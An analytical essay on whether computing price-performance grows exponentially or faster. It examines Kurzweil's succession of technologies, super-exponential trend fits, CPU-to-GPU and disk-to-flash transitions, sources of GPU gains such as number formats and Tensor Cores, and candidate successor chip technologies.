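The best-known account of how one computing technology replaces another comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, are the fifth technology to bring exponential growth to computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Each time one could no longer sustain that growth, another took over. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he stresses that the transistor was a completely different device from the vacuum tube, not a smaller version of it.

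In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil goes further and claims that the growth is "double" exponential, meaning that its rate also grows exponentially. In the Edge piece, he puts the doubling time at 12 months. He says that every two years, twice as many transistors fit on a chip and each runs twice as fast, so computing power quadruples. But the gain in speed depended on Dennard scaling, which broke down around 2006. Without that gain, the same reasoning gives a doubling time of two years, close to what researchers have found for GPUs since then.

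Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, has kept Kurzweil's chart of computation per dollar up to date. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he points out that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-run trend. In *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), the seven newest points are all NVIDIA GPUs, after 30 years of CPUs. Later versions add chips designed only for neural networks. Jurvetson isn't a neutral observer, because he has invested in a company that makes analog chips, one of the technologies that could take over next.

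Depressions and wars disrupted production, so it would count against Wright's law if they made no difference, but the chart is too coarse to show whether they did. Its gridlines are 100-fold apart, and a three-year halt in growth of 40% a year would lower all later points by less than a quarter of the distance between two lines.

Growth in performance per dollar looks less smooth in more detailed data. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus found in 2001 that growth had averaged 55% a year since 1940, but less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980. These averages imply about 60% a year or more between 1940 and 1960. Growth therefore slowed for two decades and then sped up, which fits a series of S-curves better than it fits steady acceleration.

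### Evidence for growth faster than exponential

Kurzweil's claim of acceleration has statistical support. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested it in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using six long series that Koh and Magee had compiled. The series cover data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, with a measure of cost for each, and five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only data points that beat all earlier ones. The calculation series run from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so they span several changes of technology.

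The researchers fitted a formula that includes the ordinary exponential as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

As λ approaches zero, this formula becomes the exponential e^(α + βt). If λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. For example, if λ were −0.05, a doubling time of two years would shrink by about four months per decade and reach zero after 58 years, when the formula gives infinite performance.

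λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential, but they couldn't determine what should replace it. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well as their own formula, and Kurzweil's double exponential fitted nearly as well. These alternatives almost coincide over the period covered by the data but diverge widely after it. Nagy and colleagues also warn that how well a formula fits past data is an unreliable guide to how well it will forecast. Their own formula eventually reaches infinite performance, which is impossible, so a trend that followed it would have to break down at some point.

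In one possible mechanism, an innovation that needs many separate advances arrives when the last of them is ready. The statistics of these "last arrivals" lead to the same formula. But the mechanism can produce growth that is faster than exponential, exactly exponential or slower, depending on how the waiting times vary, so it gives little reason to expect acceleration.

More recent data don't show the acceleration continuing. AI Impacts reports that computing power per dollar grew tenfold roughly every four years for a quarter of a century (a doubling time of 1.2 years), then more slowly between 2011 and 2017. The studies of GPUs since 2006 mostly find doubling times of 2 to 2.5 years, whereas continued acceleration would have brought them below 1.2 years by now.

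### A projection of 1,000-fold improvement by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Kurzweil's view to the present decade. It adds a $270 gaming card, AMD's RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and fits a double exponential by eye. On that curve, price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023, and the doubling time was still falling. The post projects roughly a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, compared with about 10-fold from an ordinary exponential.

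The post argues against trusting the slower estimates because a study of GPUs covers only one technology, whose progress will level off like any other's, whereas a century of data includes the jumps from one technology to the next. The author argues that anyone who used an exponential for ten-year forecasts at any time in the past century would have been consistently wrong. Nordhaus's figures contradict this, at least if the claim is that such forecasts were always too low. A forecaster who extended the growth of 1940 to 1960 would have been much too optimistic about the next two decades.

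The 1,000-fold figure is also higher than the stated doubling time suggests. Seven years of doubling every 0.93 years gives a factor of about 185. To reach 1,000, the doubling time would have to fall to about half a year by 2030. The author says in the comments that he or she estimated the figure by looking at the plot and that it could be as low as 100-fold.

The first years of the forecast period have passed. At a constant doubling time of 0.93 years, performance per dollar would have risen about eightfold from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the actual rise for the average AI chip at 2.5-fold, from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar.

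Two differences between the measures could favor the post. First, the post counts raw operations, while Epoch AI multiplies them by the number of bits. Buyers mostly moved from chips whose shortest main format was 8 bits to chips that also handle 4-bit numbers, so counting raw operations would roughly double the rise, to about fivefold. Second, the post follows the best-value hardware rather than the average purchase. In Epoch AI's data, the best value at the end of 2025 was Google's TPU v6e, at 5.9 times that of an H100. The best-value group of chips in early 2023 averaged 1.3 times, so the best available value rose at most 4.6-fold. Neither adjustment alone brings the rise to eightfold. Both together might, but only by counting every shorter number format as progress and comparing a single chip with a group average.

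Growth came close to the post's rate in one year. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar on average than those bought in 2024, compared with the 111% a year implied by a doubling time of 0.93 years. But chips bought in 2024 offered only 23% more than those bought in 2023. By Epoch AI's measure, performance per dollar would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year for five years from the end of 2025 to complete a 1,000-fold improvement.

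Several commenters on the post doubted it at the time. A former chip designer noted that, according to figures on Wikipedia, one 100-fold improvement took 6 years from 1997, the next took 9, and the latest took 11, so the doubling time had grown from 0.9 to 1.7 years. Another commenter pointed out that the post listed an NVIDIA RTX 4090 at 83 trillion 8-bit operations a second, when its Tensor Cores can do about 660 trillion. The choice of whether to count Tensor Cores can therefore move a point on the chart eightfold, as much as the whole improvement that the post's rate implies up to the end of 2025.

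The author replied that performance per dollar can also rise because chips become cheaper, even if they don't get much faster. But even eliminating a 90% profit margin would contribute only a factor of 10 to the 1,000-fold increase.

### Objections to succession

Kurzweil's chart shows the machines that turned out to be important and omits technologies that failed to take over, so it would show a neat sequence of successors even if most potential successors had failed. Anyone drawing the chart also has to decide which machines to include and where one technology ends and the next begins. Jurvetson himself warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

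Nagy and colleagues answered part of this objection by using a dataset that others had compiled and a fixed rule for choosing points. But a series of records can never fall, and it still leaves out the failures. Moore's law is also hard to refute when people are vague about its doubling time. Sood and colleagues point out that people quote it as either 12 or 18 months, which means a 1,000-fold or 100-fold improvement over ten years.

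Some technologies have never had a successor. Airliners fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s, and nothing replaced Concorde, which was twice as fast, when it left service in 2003. Processor clock speeds grew rapidly until the early 2000s and have risen little since. Supporters of succession can reply that computing kept improving by doing more operations at once. That helped with work that can be split into parallel parts, such as neural networks, but not with programs that have to run one step at a time. Whether a technology has had a successor can therefore depend on how broadly one defines its job.

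Technologies may not improve along an S-curve. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies and found that most improved in irregular steps, with long periods of little change between them. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once, and sometimes never. In their later study with James and Zhu of 25 technologies in six markets, a model of steps and waits predicted performance better than several S-shaped curves did. Moore's law didn't hold for all the technologies even within a single market.

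If technologies improve in steps, a flat period is poor evidence that one has matured. The performance per dollar of AI chips hardly grew in the year and a half to mid-2024, then rose when Blackwell arrived. Someone expecting an S-curve could have wrongly concluded during that period that the technology was maturing. Optical lithography, which prints circuits onto chips, also appeared to level off, but *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites Henderson's finding that the apparent flattening did not last. The paper concludes that S-curves can describe short stretches of data but that whole fields improve exponentially over the long term.

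Believers in succession can accept much of this, because they need only claim that new technologies replace old ones in time, not that each follows a neat S-curve. But this makes their view harder to test, since they can credit a successor if a field keeps improving and say the successor hasn't arrived yet if it pauses. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on goals for computing research, says the industry has invented its way around barriers for a century, but also notes that no exponential growth can go on forever.

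### What could replace today's chips

Chips designed only for AI, such as Google's TPUs, are now taking over from GPUs. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, explains that specialized chips won because they do more arithmetic for each memory access and less work to control instructions. He also notes that the time between process nodes is increasing. Specialized chips use the same kind of transistor as GPUs, so in Kurzweil's terms they still belong to the fifth technology. Specialization can make a design less wasteful, but it doesn't raise the limit on what the transistors can do.

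A true successor would work differently. Four candidates have reached at least the stage of working test chips.

**Optical computing** does arithmetic with light. In April 2025 the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor had run standard neural networks for recognizing images and processing text. It did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on roughly 80 watts. An H100 does about 990 trillion on up to 700 watts, so the H100 is about 15 times as fast and uses less energy per operation. Light is closer to large-scale use for moving data between chips, and NVIDIA announced network switches with built-in optical links in 2025.

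**Analog computing** represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltage. If a memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, the current through it is the input voltage times the weight, and currents that meet in a wire add up by themselves. The chip therefore does a multiply-add without fetching the weight from memory, but noise limits its precision. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described a machine that combines analog electronics with light. It ran models with a few thousand weights, whereas large language models have billions.

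**Stacked logic** puts transistors in layers instead of making each one smaller. It is the least radical candidate and the furthest developed. Since 2023, AMD has sold AI chips with processor dies stacked on other dies. Building the layers directly on one another would allow far more connections between them. In December 2025, a team from Stanford and other American universities presented a chip built this way in a commercial factory and reported about four times the performance of a comparable flat chip. The drawback is heat. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that extra layers don't make transistors more efficient, so most of them would have to stay off most of the time. Each layer also adds manufacturing steps, so stacking makes computing cheaper only if performance rises by more than the manufacturing cost.

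**Reversible computing** avoids erasing information, because erasure always uses some energy, and recovers part of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered energy in this way. But reversible circuits need more operations and more space for the same calculation. They would mainly save electricity, which is a small part of the cost of large training runs. Performance per dollar of purchase price could fall unless the reduced heat allows chips to run much faster.

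Having several candidates improves the odds that one will succeed, but it may not bring success sooner. Sood and colleagues found that when more technologies competed in a market, each improved less often and in smaller steps. One explanation they consider is that the rivals share a limited supply of money and researchers.

None of the more radical candidates seems close to offering cheaper AI computing than a GPU. Suppose one of them has a fifteenth of a GPU's performance per dollar today, the same ratio as the speed of Lightmatter's processor to that of an H100. If it doubled its performance per dollar every year while GPUs improved by 41% a year, it would take almost eight years to catch up. A new kind of device could then keep performance per dollar on trend in the mid-2030s, but until 2030 most of the improvement will probably have to come from better versions of the chips companies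 already make.

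## From CPUs to GPUs

The move from CPUs to GPUs is the best-known recent case of one computing technology taking over from another. CPUs stopped improving at their old rate around 2004, NVIDIA released CUDA two years later, and within a decade GPUs had replaced CPUs at the leading edge of Jurvetson's chart. The timing fits the theory of succession well. But GPUs use the same kind of transistor as CPUs, so we may not learn much from this case about what happens when transistors themselves stop improving.

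### Why CPUs slowed down

Hennessy (2019) estimates that microprocessors became 1.4 times as fast every year for over 40 years, a total gain of about a millionfold. Clock speed contributed most, rising more than 1,300-fold, from 3 million ticks a second to 4 billion.

That rise depended on Dennard scaling. The power a circuit uses is

power = frequency × C × V²,

where *C* is its capacitance and *V* its voltage. A new process node typically made transistors 30% smaller in each direction, so twice as many fit in the same area. If *C* and *V* both fall by 30% and the frequency rises by 40%, each transistor uses 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7², or 0.48 times as much power. Twice as many transistors then produce about as much heat as before. But if the voltage can't fall, each one uses 0.98 times as much power, and the heat from the same area almost doubles.

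*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) shows what this did to Intel's desktop processors, using a standard set of test programs. Most of the tests measure single-thread performance, the speed at which a chip runs one sequence of instructions. The last column shows performance when several copies of a program run at once.

| Period | Whole-number programs | Floating-point programs | Several copies, whole-number |
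|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% a year | 64% | 62% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% |

At 58% a year, speed doubles every year and a half. At 17%, it takes 4.4 years.

After 2004, Intel and its competitors used their extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps only if programmers can divide the work. If a share *p* of a program can run in parallel on *n* cores, Amdahl's law gives

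speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, 32 cores make it 7.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Heat also became a problem again, because a chip with many cores may be unable to run them all at full speed. Even the tests that run several copies of a program at once, which are easy to divide among cores, improved much more slowly than before.

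### The dispute over Intel's prices

Falling prices could still have made CPUs much better value, but economists disagree about how fast prices fell. The official US price index shows microprocessor prices falling by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimates that the price of a chip of a given quality fell by 43% a year. The official figure implies that performance per dollar grew by 9% a year, or 1.5-fold over the five years, while the paper's estimate implies growth of 75% a year, or 17-fold.

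The official index follows the price of each model over time. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* explains that this worked as long as Intel cut the prices of its old chips whenever it brought out new ones. Suppose a chip costs $300 and Intel launches one that is twice as fast for the same price. If Intel cuts the old chip to $150, the index correctly falls by half. In the mid-2000s, Intel began to leave its old list prices mostly unchanged. The old chip then stays at $300, the new one enters the index as a separate product, and the index doesn't move, although buyers get the same improvement.

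Byrne and colleagues avoided this with a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then how fast the price of a given quality falls. Flamm also built one, using detailed data on each chip's characteristics, and found that price declines had slowed markedly. He thinks the finding that Intel's prices kept falling at their old rate most likely results from variables missing from the model. If newer chips were cheaper partly because they had less of something the model left out, the model would overstate technical progress.

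Flamm's speed data also make the 43% figure hard to believe. If chips get 17% to 25% faster each year, performance per dollar can grow by 75% a year only if the typical chip also gets about 30% cheaper each year. According to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, Byrne and colleagues themselves asked why computer prices had fallen so slowly if the chips inside had become so much cheaper, and they suspected that the official computer prices were wrong too.

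The official 8% is probably too low and the 43% too high. If the 43% were right, CPUs would have been improving faster per dollar than GPUs have since 2006, so GPUs would not have revived stalled progress. Prices may not settle the question. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned in 2006 that chip prices can be a poor guide to the pace of technology, even over moderately long periods.

### How a GPU does the same work

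Suppose a program has to double each of a million numbers. A CPU core fetches an instruction, decodes it, fetches a number, doubles it and stores the result. To avoid waiting, it predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early, discarding the work if the prediction was wrong. It also keeps recently used data in a large cache. These features make a single sequence of instructions run quickly, but they use chip area and energy. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the example of an ARM processor that uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, when adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.032 picojoules. Bill Dally is NVIDIA's chief scientist, so he has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the basic point is not controversial.

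A GPU contains many processing blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. In each block, the control circuits fetch and decode one instruction for a group of 32 threads, and simple cores apply it to each thread's own data, so the work of fetching and decoding is shared across 32 results. If a group has to wait for data, the block switches to another group that is ready. With enough groups, it can keep its cores busy without guessing which instructions come next and with less cache per thread, which leaves more silicon for arithmetic.

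The design works badly when threads in a group need to do different things. If half of the threads have to double their numbers and the other half have to halve them, the group does the doubling first and then the halving, with half of its threads idle each time. Computers with GPUs still need CPUs for the steps that can't run in parallel.

### From CUDA to Tensor Cores

Early GPUs had separate circuits for different stages of drawing a picture. In 2006 NVIDIA replaced these with identical cores that could do many kinds of calculation, and CUDA gave programmers access to them. People had tried running neural networks on GPUs before then. *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks* (Dai, 2019) cites a test in which a gaming card ran a neural network 3.3 times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

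The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that recognized images far better than its rivals. Its creators trained it on two GTX 580 cards, which had cost $499 each at launch, according to Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025). NVIDIA had developed these cards for gamers, so AI researchers benefited from a large existing market. Scientists in other fields also adopted GPUs. Harris reports in a company blog post, *3 Ways NVIDIA Is Powering the Industrial Revolution*, that over 85% of the 100 fastest supercomputers now use them.

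NVIDIA then began to adapt its chips to neural networks. The cores of the P100, released in 2016, could do two 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle instead of one 32-bit multiply-add. The Tensor Cores introduced in 2017 could each do 64 per cycle, four for each number in a four-by-four matrix product.

A Tensor Core is much larger than an ordinary core, so comparing 64 with two exaggerates the gain. It is fairer to compare whole processing blocks:

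| Chip | Year | Circuits | Multiply-adds per tick, per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | Ordinary cores, FP32 | 64 |
| P100 | 2016 | Ordinary cores, FP16 | 128 |
| V100 | 2017 | Tensor Cores, FP16 | 512 |
| A100 | 2020 | Tensor Cores, FP16 | 1,024 |
| H100 | 2022 | Tensor Cores, FP16 | 2,048 |

By this measure, the first Tensor Cores made a block four times as fast in FP16.

### Where the thousandfold gain came from

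In 2023 Dally presented a chart of how fast NVIDIA's best chips could run a trained neural network. The K20X of 2012 reached 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 reached 4,000 trillion, a gain of about 1,000 times, which Dally divided into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the chart to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
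|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Process node | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Silicon area | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Multiplied together, the factors match the measured gains, but how much each one contributed is less certain. By the usual rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles speed, so going from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 4, not Dally's 16. In a later talk, Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explains that his figure is based on the multiplier circuit. As in long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work by a factor of four. His energy figures support this, with a 32-bit floating-point multiplication taking 3.7 picojoules and an 8-bit whole-number one taking 0.2. In its account of the same gain, The Next Platform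 attributes a factor of 4 to number formats and 100 to architecture.

The factor for complex instructions comes from spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules on a GPU, whatever the instruction does.

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
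| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| Four-by-four matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.1 pJ |

Energy per operation falls 14-fold from the first row to the last, close to Dally's 12.5. His slides show overhead falling from 2,000% to 22%, which looks more dramatic, but the first figure is relative to the arithmetic alone, while the second appears to be a share of the total.

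The process node accounts for much more of the gain if we count transistors. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and ran at 0.73 billion clock cycles a second, while the H100 has 80 billion and runs at about 1.83 billion. Eleven times as many transistors running 2.5 times as fast would give a 28-fold gain even if engineers had found no better way to use them. The remaining factor of 36 is the product of 2 for sparsity, 4 for number formats (by the rule of thumb) and about 4.5 for better design. A small part of the 28-fold gain comes from the H100 being a larger chip.

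The two accounts measure different things. Dally measures process nodes by performance per watt, because heat limits how much work a chip can do. The H100 uses about three times as much power as the K20X, so each operation had to use about 340 times less energy, and better transistors contributed only a factor of 2.5 to that. The H100 needed both lower energy per operation, to keep from overheating, and more transistors, to build all the new multipliers.

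### Huang's law

Jensen Huang said in 2018 that NVIDIA's GPUs had sped up certain molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, whereas Moore's law would have given a tenfold gain. He called this a new law, and journalists named it Huang's law. The Chip Letter recounts that the *Wall Street Journal* took up the name in 2020, using figures from Dally that showed a 317-fold gain in AI calculations since 2012, or more than a doubling every year.

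The journalist Joel Hruska replied that Huang's law couldn't exist independently of Moore's law, that eight years were too few to establish it, and that the easy gains would run out. He suggested waiting until 2030. The transistor counts support his first objection more than Dally's breakdown does. The Chip Letter defends a weaker version of the law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate.

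Del Sozzo and colleagues say that mixing number formats, as this law does, nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. For the best NVIDIA GPU of each year, they find that FP16 speed grew by 68.7% a year. At that rate, speed would grow about 530-fold in 12 years, compared with Dally's 5,000-fold.

The speed of these top GPUs grew by 68.7% a year, close to the rate Intel's processors achieved in the late 1990s. But the GPUs' launch prices rose by 22.7% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only about 37% a year.

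### A new design on the same transistors

Transistors were a new device with far more room to improve than the vacuum tubes they replaced, whereas GPUs are a better arrangement of the same kind of transistors that CPUs use. TSMC makes both CPUs and GPUs for AMD, so if TSMC could no longer improve its transistors, progress in both would slow.

Gains from better chip design can also run out. Dally says that instruction overhead is down to about 11% on current GPUs, so removing the rest would save at most about a ninth of the energy. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4, and designers can halve them only twice more. The B200 gained a factor of two by combining two of the largest chips a factory can print, but this takes twice as much silicon, so it does little for performance per dollar.

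Without such gains, the remaining growth would be about 10% a year if better transistors contributed a factor of 2.5 over the past decade, or about 40% a year if they contributed a factor of 28. The lower figure is more relevant if the main limit on a chip is heat, and the higher one if it is the number of transistors.

In 2024 Dally predicted another tenfold gain in efficiency from design, through better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but he didn't say when. That would be 47% a year if it took six years and 21% a year if it took twelve, compared with 81% a year for past gains in efficiency. He bases the prediction partly on a test chip that does 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as an H100. But the chip reaches this figure with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and at its lowest voltage. At that voltage its clock runs at less than a tenth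 of its highest speed, which saves electricity but gives much less speed for each dollar of silicon.

### The reply from custom chips

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips suggest that specialization can go further. They leave out the graphics circuits and much else that a GPU needs to serve many kinds of customers. Dai reports that the first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its time and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

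That lead was so large partly because the GPUs in the comparison had no Tensor Cores. The TPU was built around matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, and within a few years NVIDIA had added circuits for both matrix multiplication and 8-bit arithmetic. Dally now claims that GPUs are about as efficient as dedicated chips, according to Merritt's NVIDIA blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*. TPUs and Trainium still look like much better value in Epoch AI's data, but as discussed earlier, NVIDIA's profit margin could account for much of the difference. Competition from these chips may therefore lower prices once without making the technology improve faster.

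Custom chips can gain more by moving data less. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, while reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes 5. A designer who knows exactly which calculations a chip will run can keep more of the data nearby. The risk is that AI developers change their methods during the years it takes to design the chip.

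Specialization can also produce large gains again when people apply it to a new task. Dally and two colleagues designed a chip for assembling DNA sequences that was up to 15,000 times as fast as existing methods. But chip designers have already made the large gains from specializing for neural networks. Andrews's university lecture, *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*, draws on work by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who argue that specialized chips will reach a limit once the number of transistors stops growing, because there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed number of them for a given task.

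### The users left on CPUs

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) describes a decades-long cycle in which CPU sales paid for innovation, innovation made CPUs faster and cheaper, and more industries then bought them. Specialized chips rarely made sense while this lasted, because CPUs soon caught up. A custom chip that is ten times as fast as a CPU keeps its lead for five years if CPUs improve by 58% a year, but for almost 15 years if they improve by 17%. The slowdown in CPUs therefore made it worthwhile to replace them, since a company that designs a custom chip today has much longer to recover its costs.

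In the 2021 version of their paper, Thompson and Spanuth argue that computing is splitting into a fast lane and a slow lane. Applications in the fast lane, such as neural networks, get powerful specialized chips, while the others stay on CPUs, which improve more and more slowly. A specialized chip needs a large speedup or many buyers to pay for its design, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Specialization Vs. Generalization In Processors* also points out, so small or irregular applications stay on CPUs. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the split reinforces itself. When a group of users leaves CPUs, less money is available to improve them, so CPUs improve more slowly and the next group has more reason to leave.

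The same thing can happen to GPU users, as the slow progress in FP64 shows. Scientists who need 64-bit numbers once benefited from NVIDIA's improvements along with everyone else, but they are now a small group of customers compared with AI companies. They and CPU users still gain something from the AI boom, because orders for AI chips help TSMC pay for new process nodes, which CPU makers can also use.

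## From hard disks to solid-state drives

Storage is a harder test for the theory of succession than GPUs, because flash memory is a different device from the magnetic disk. The price of a terabyte of disk storage fell by about 40% a year until around 2010, then by only about 7% a year until 2025. Meanwhile, flash drives, or solid-state drives (SSDs), took over in phones and almost all laptops. But as far as price records show, a terabyte of flash has never cost less than a terabyte of disk, so flash didn't restore the earlier rate of progress.

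### How each technology stores a bit

A hard disk contains spinning platters with a thin magnetic coating. A small head floats over each surface on a cushion of air. It writes a bit by magnetizing a tiny patch of the coating in one of two directions, and reads the bit by sensing the direction. The patches lie along circular tracks, so

bits per square inch = bits per inch of track × tracks per inch.

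Making the patches 30% shorter and the tracks 30% narrower doubles the density (1/0.7² ≈ 2). The motor, arm, heads and casing cost about the same either way, so a terabyte costs about half as much.

Each patch consists of many magnetic grains, and as patches shrink, the grains must shrink too. If they get too small, ordinary warmth can flip them and erase data. A coating that holds its magnetization more firmly prevents this, but the head's field is too weak to write on it. In 2005 Toshiba began selling disks with perpendicular recording, in which the magnetization points into the platter instead of along it, which allowed another large increase in density. By 2022, according to *Snowmass 2021 Computational Frontier CompF4 Topical Group Report* (2022), a study of computing for particle physics, density had largely stagnated and manufacturers were adding platters instead. An extra platter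 adds capacity, but it also adds the cost of the platter and its heads. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) uses a laser to heat a spot for less than a billionth of a second. The spot is easy to magnetize while hot and holds its data firmly once it cools.

A flash drive stores data as electric charge trapped in transistors. The charge changes the voltage that turns a transistor on, so the drive can read a cell by testing which voltage works. Manufacturers first lowered costs by making the cells smaller, which fits more of them on a wafer. They also put more bits in each cell. A cell that stores *n* bits needs 2ⁿ distinguishable levels of charge, so each extra bit doubles the number of levels but adds less capacity than the one before:

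| Bits per cell | Levels of charge | Gain in capacity over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 (TLC) | 8 | 50% |
| 4 (QLC) | 16 | 33% |
| 5 (PLC) | 32 | 25% |

Cells with more levels are slower and wear out sooner. Since the 2010s, most of the savings have come from stacking cells in layers. A factory deposits many layers and etches holes through the whole stack, so it doesn't have to repeat the expensive printing steps for every layer. TechRadar's *Hard disk drives could finally be out by Christmas* mentions chips with 232 and 238 layers, which Micron and SK Hynix announced in 2022. Stacking works better for flash than for processors because a flash drive uses only a few of its cells at a time and so produces less heat.

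### Disk prices before and after 2010

The longest price record comes from John McCallum, who looks for the cheapest disk drives on sale. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) adjusts his figures for inflation, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends his list to 2026 with prices from Amazon. The table below includes one of his figures, as quoted by AI Impacts (2015).

The other prices come from less systematic sources. The figure for 2000 comes from Cost of Computing, an anonymous compilation. Three blog posts give drive prices from the time they were written: Sagacious Iconoclast's *50th Anniversary of Computer Disk Drive Memory* (2006), EB Misfit's *Hard Disc Prices* (2010), and *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*. The last two rows use data-center prices from the storage company VDURA, published in StorageNewsletter's *SSD Prices Settle into a Costly New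 Normal at ~6.5x Year-Ago Levels* (2026).

| Date | Disk price per terabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000 | Cost of Computing |
| September 2006 | $500 | Sagacious Iconoclast |
| November 2010 | $50 | EB Misfit |
| May 2015 | $32 | AI Impacts |
| Mid-2019 | $19 | *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $16.50 | StorageNewsletter |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $41 | StorageNewsletter |

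These prices cover different kinds of drives and ignore inflation, so only the broad trend is meaningful. But the slowdown around 2010 is far too large to be explained by the mix of drives. The price fell 200-fold in the decade up to 2010 and threefold in the next 15 years. If it had kept falling by 40% a year, a terabyte would have cost about 3 cents in 2025.

Kryder's law dates from the fast period. In 2005 *Scientific American* gave this name to an observation by Mark Kryder, head of research at the disk maker Seagate, that disk density was growing faster than Moore's law. BGR's *This Is What A 5MB Hard Drive Cost In The 1980s* states the law as a doubling of density every 13 months. At a constant price per drive, a terabyte would get 47% cheaper every year, close to the 42% a year that the table shows for 2006 to 2010.

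Estimates of when the slowdown began differ. AI Impacts found no substantial fall in price between 2011 and 2015, BGR puts the change at about 2012, and *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* puts it at about 2016. The floods in Thailand probably account for some of this disagreement. Between July 2011 and January 2012, they hit factories that made a big share of the world's disks, and prices jumped. Prices then fell for several years from their peak in early 2012, but this was mostly recovery from the floods. The floods can't explain the slowdown itself, because prices didn't return to the old trend after the factories reopened.

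An exponential time trend fitted to the fast years would therefore have failed badly. Wright's law might have done better. If we assume that the total capacity ever shipped grew by 20% a year after 2010, the *b* of 0.91 that Lafond and colleagues measured for hard disks implies that costs should have fallen by 15% a year. That is much slower than before but still about twice the actual rate. So slower growth in production could explain part of the slowdown, but probably not all of it.

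The analyst David Floyer gives production a larger role. In theCUBE Research's *Using Volume, Value, & Velocity to Forecast AI*, he argues that when phones and PCs moved to flash, disk makers lost the volume they needed to make new methods such as HAMR cheaper than the old ones. Disk shipments did peak in 2010, at about 650 million drives. But the density problem appeared at about the same time, and we can't tell from prices alone which mattered more. Floyer also adds two terms to the exponent in Wright's law, for how useful a technology is and how intensively people use it. Forecasters set both by judgment, so they can make the formula fit almost any history.

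### Engineers often moved the limits

Disks also show how hard it is to tell when a technology has reached its limits. In two 1992 papers, the management scholar Clayton Christensen used the history of disk drives to examine whether S-curves can tell managers when to switch technologies. The first paper, on components, describes how IBM moved early to a new kind of read-write head. Fujitsu and Hitachi kept improving the old ferrite heads and reached densities well beyond those at which IBM had abandoned them. The point at which progress levelled off therefore depended on the company as well as the technology. Christensen suggested that progress sometimes stops because managers expect it to stop and move their engineers elsewhere.

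The later history of disks supports his view on density. In their 2022 report, the physicists thought perpendicular recording was unlikely to exceed 20 TB per drive. By January 2025, the largest drives used HAMR and held 36 TB.

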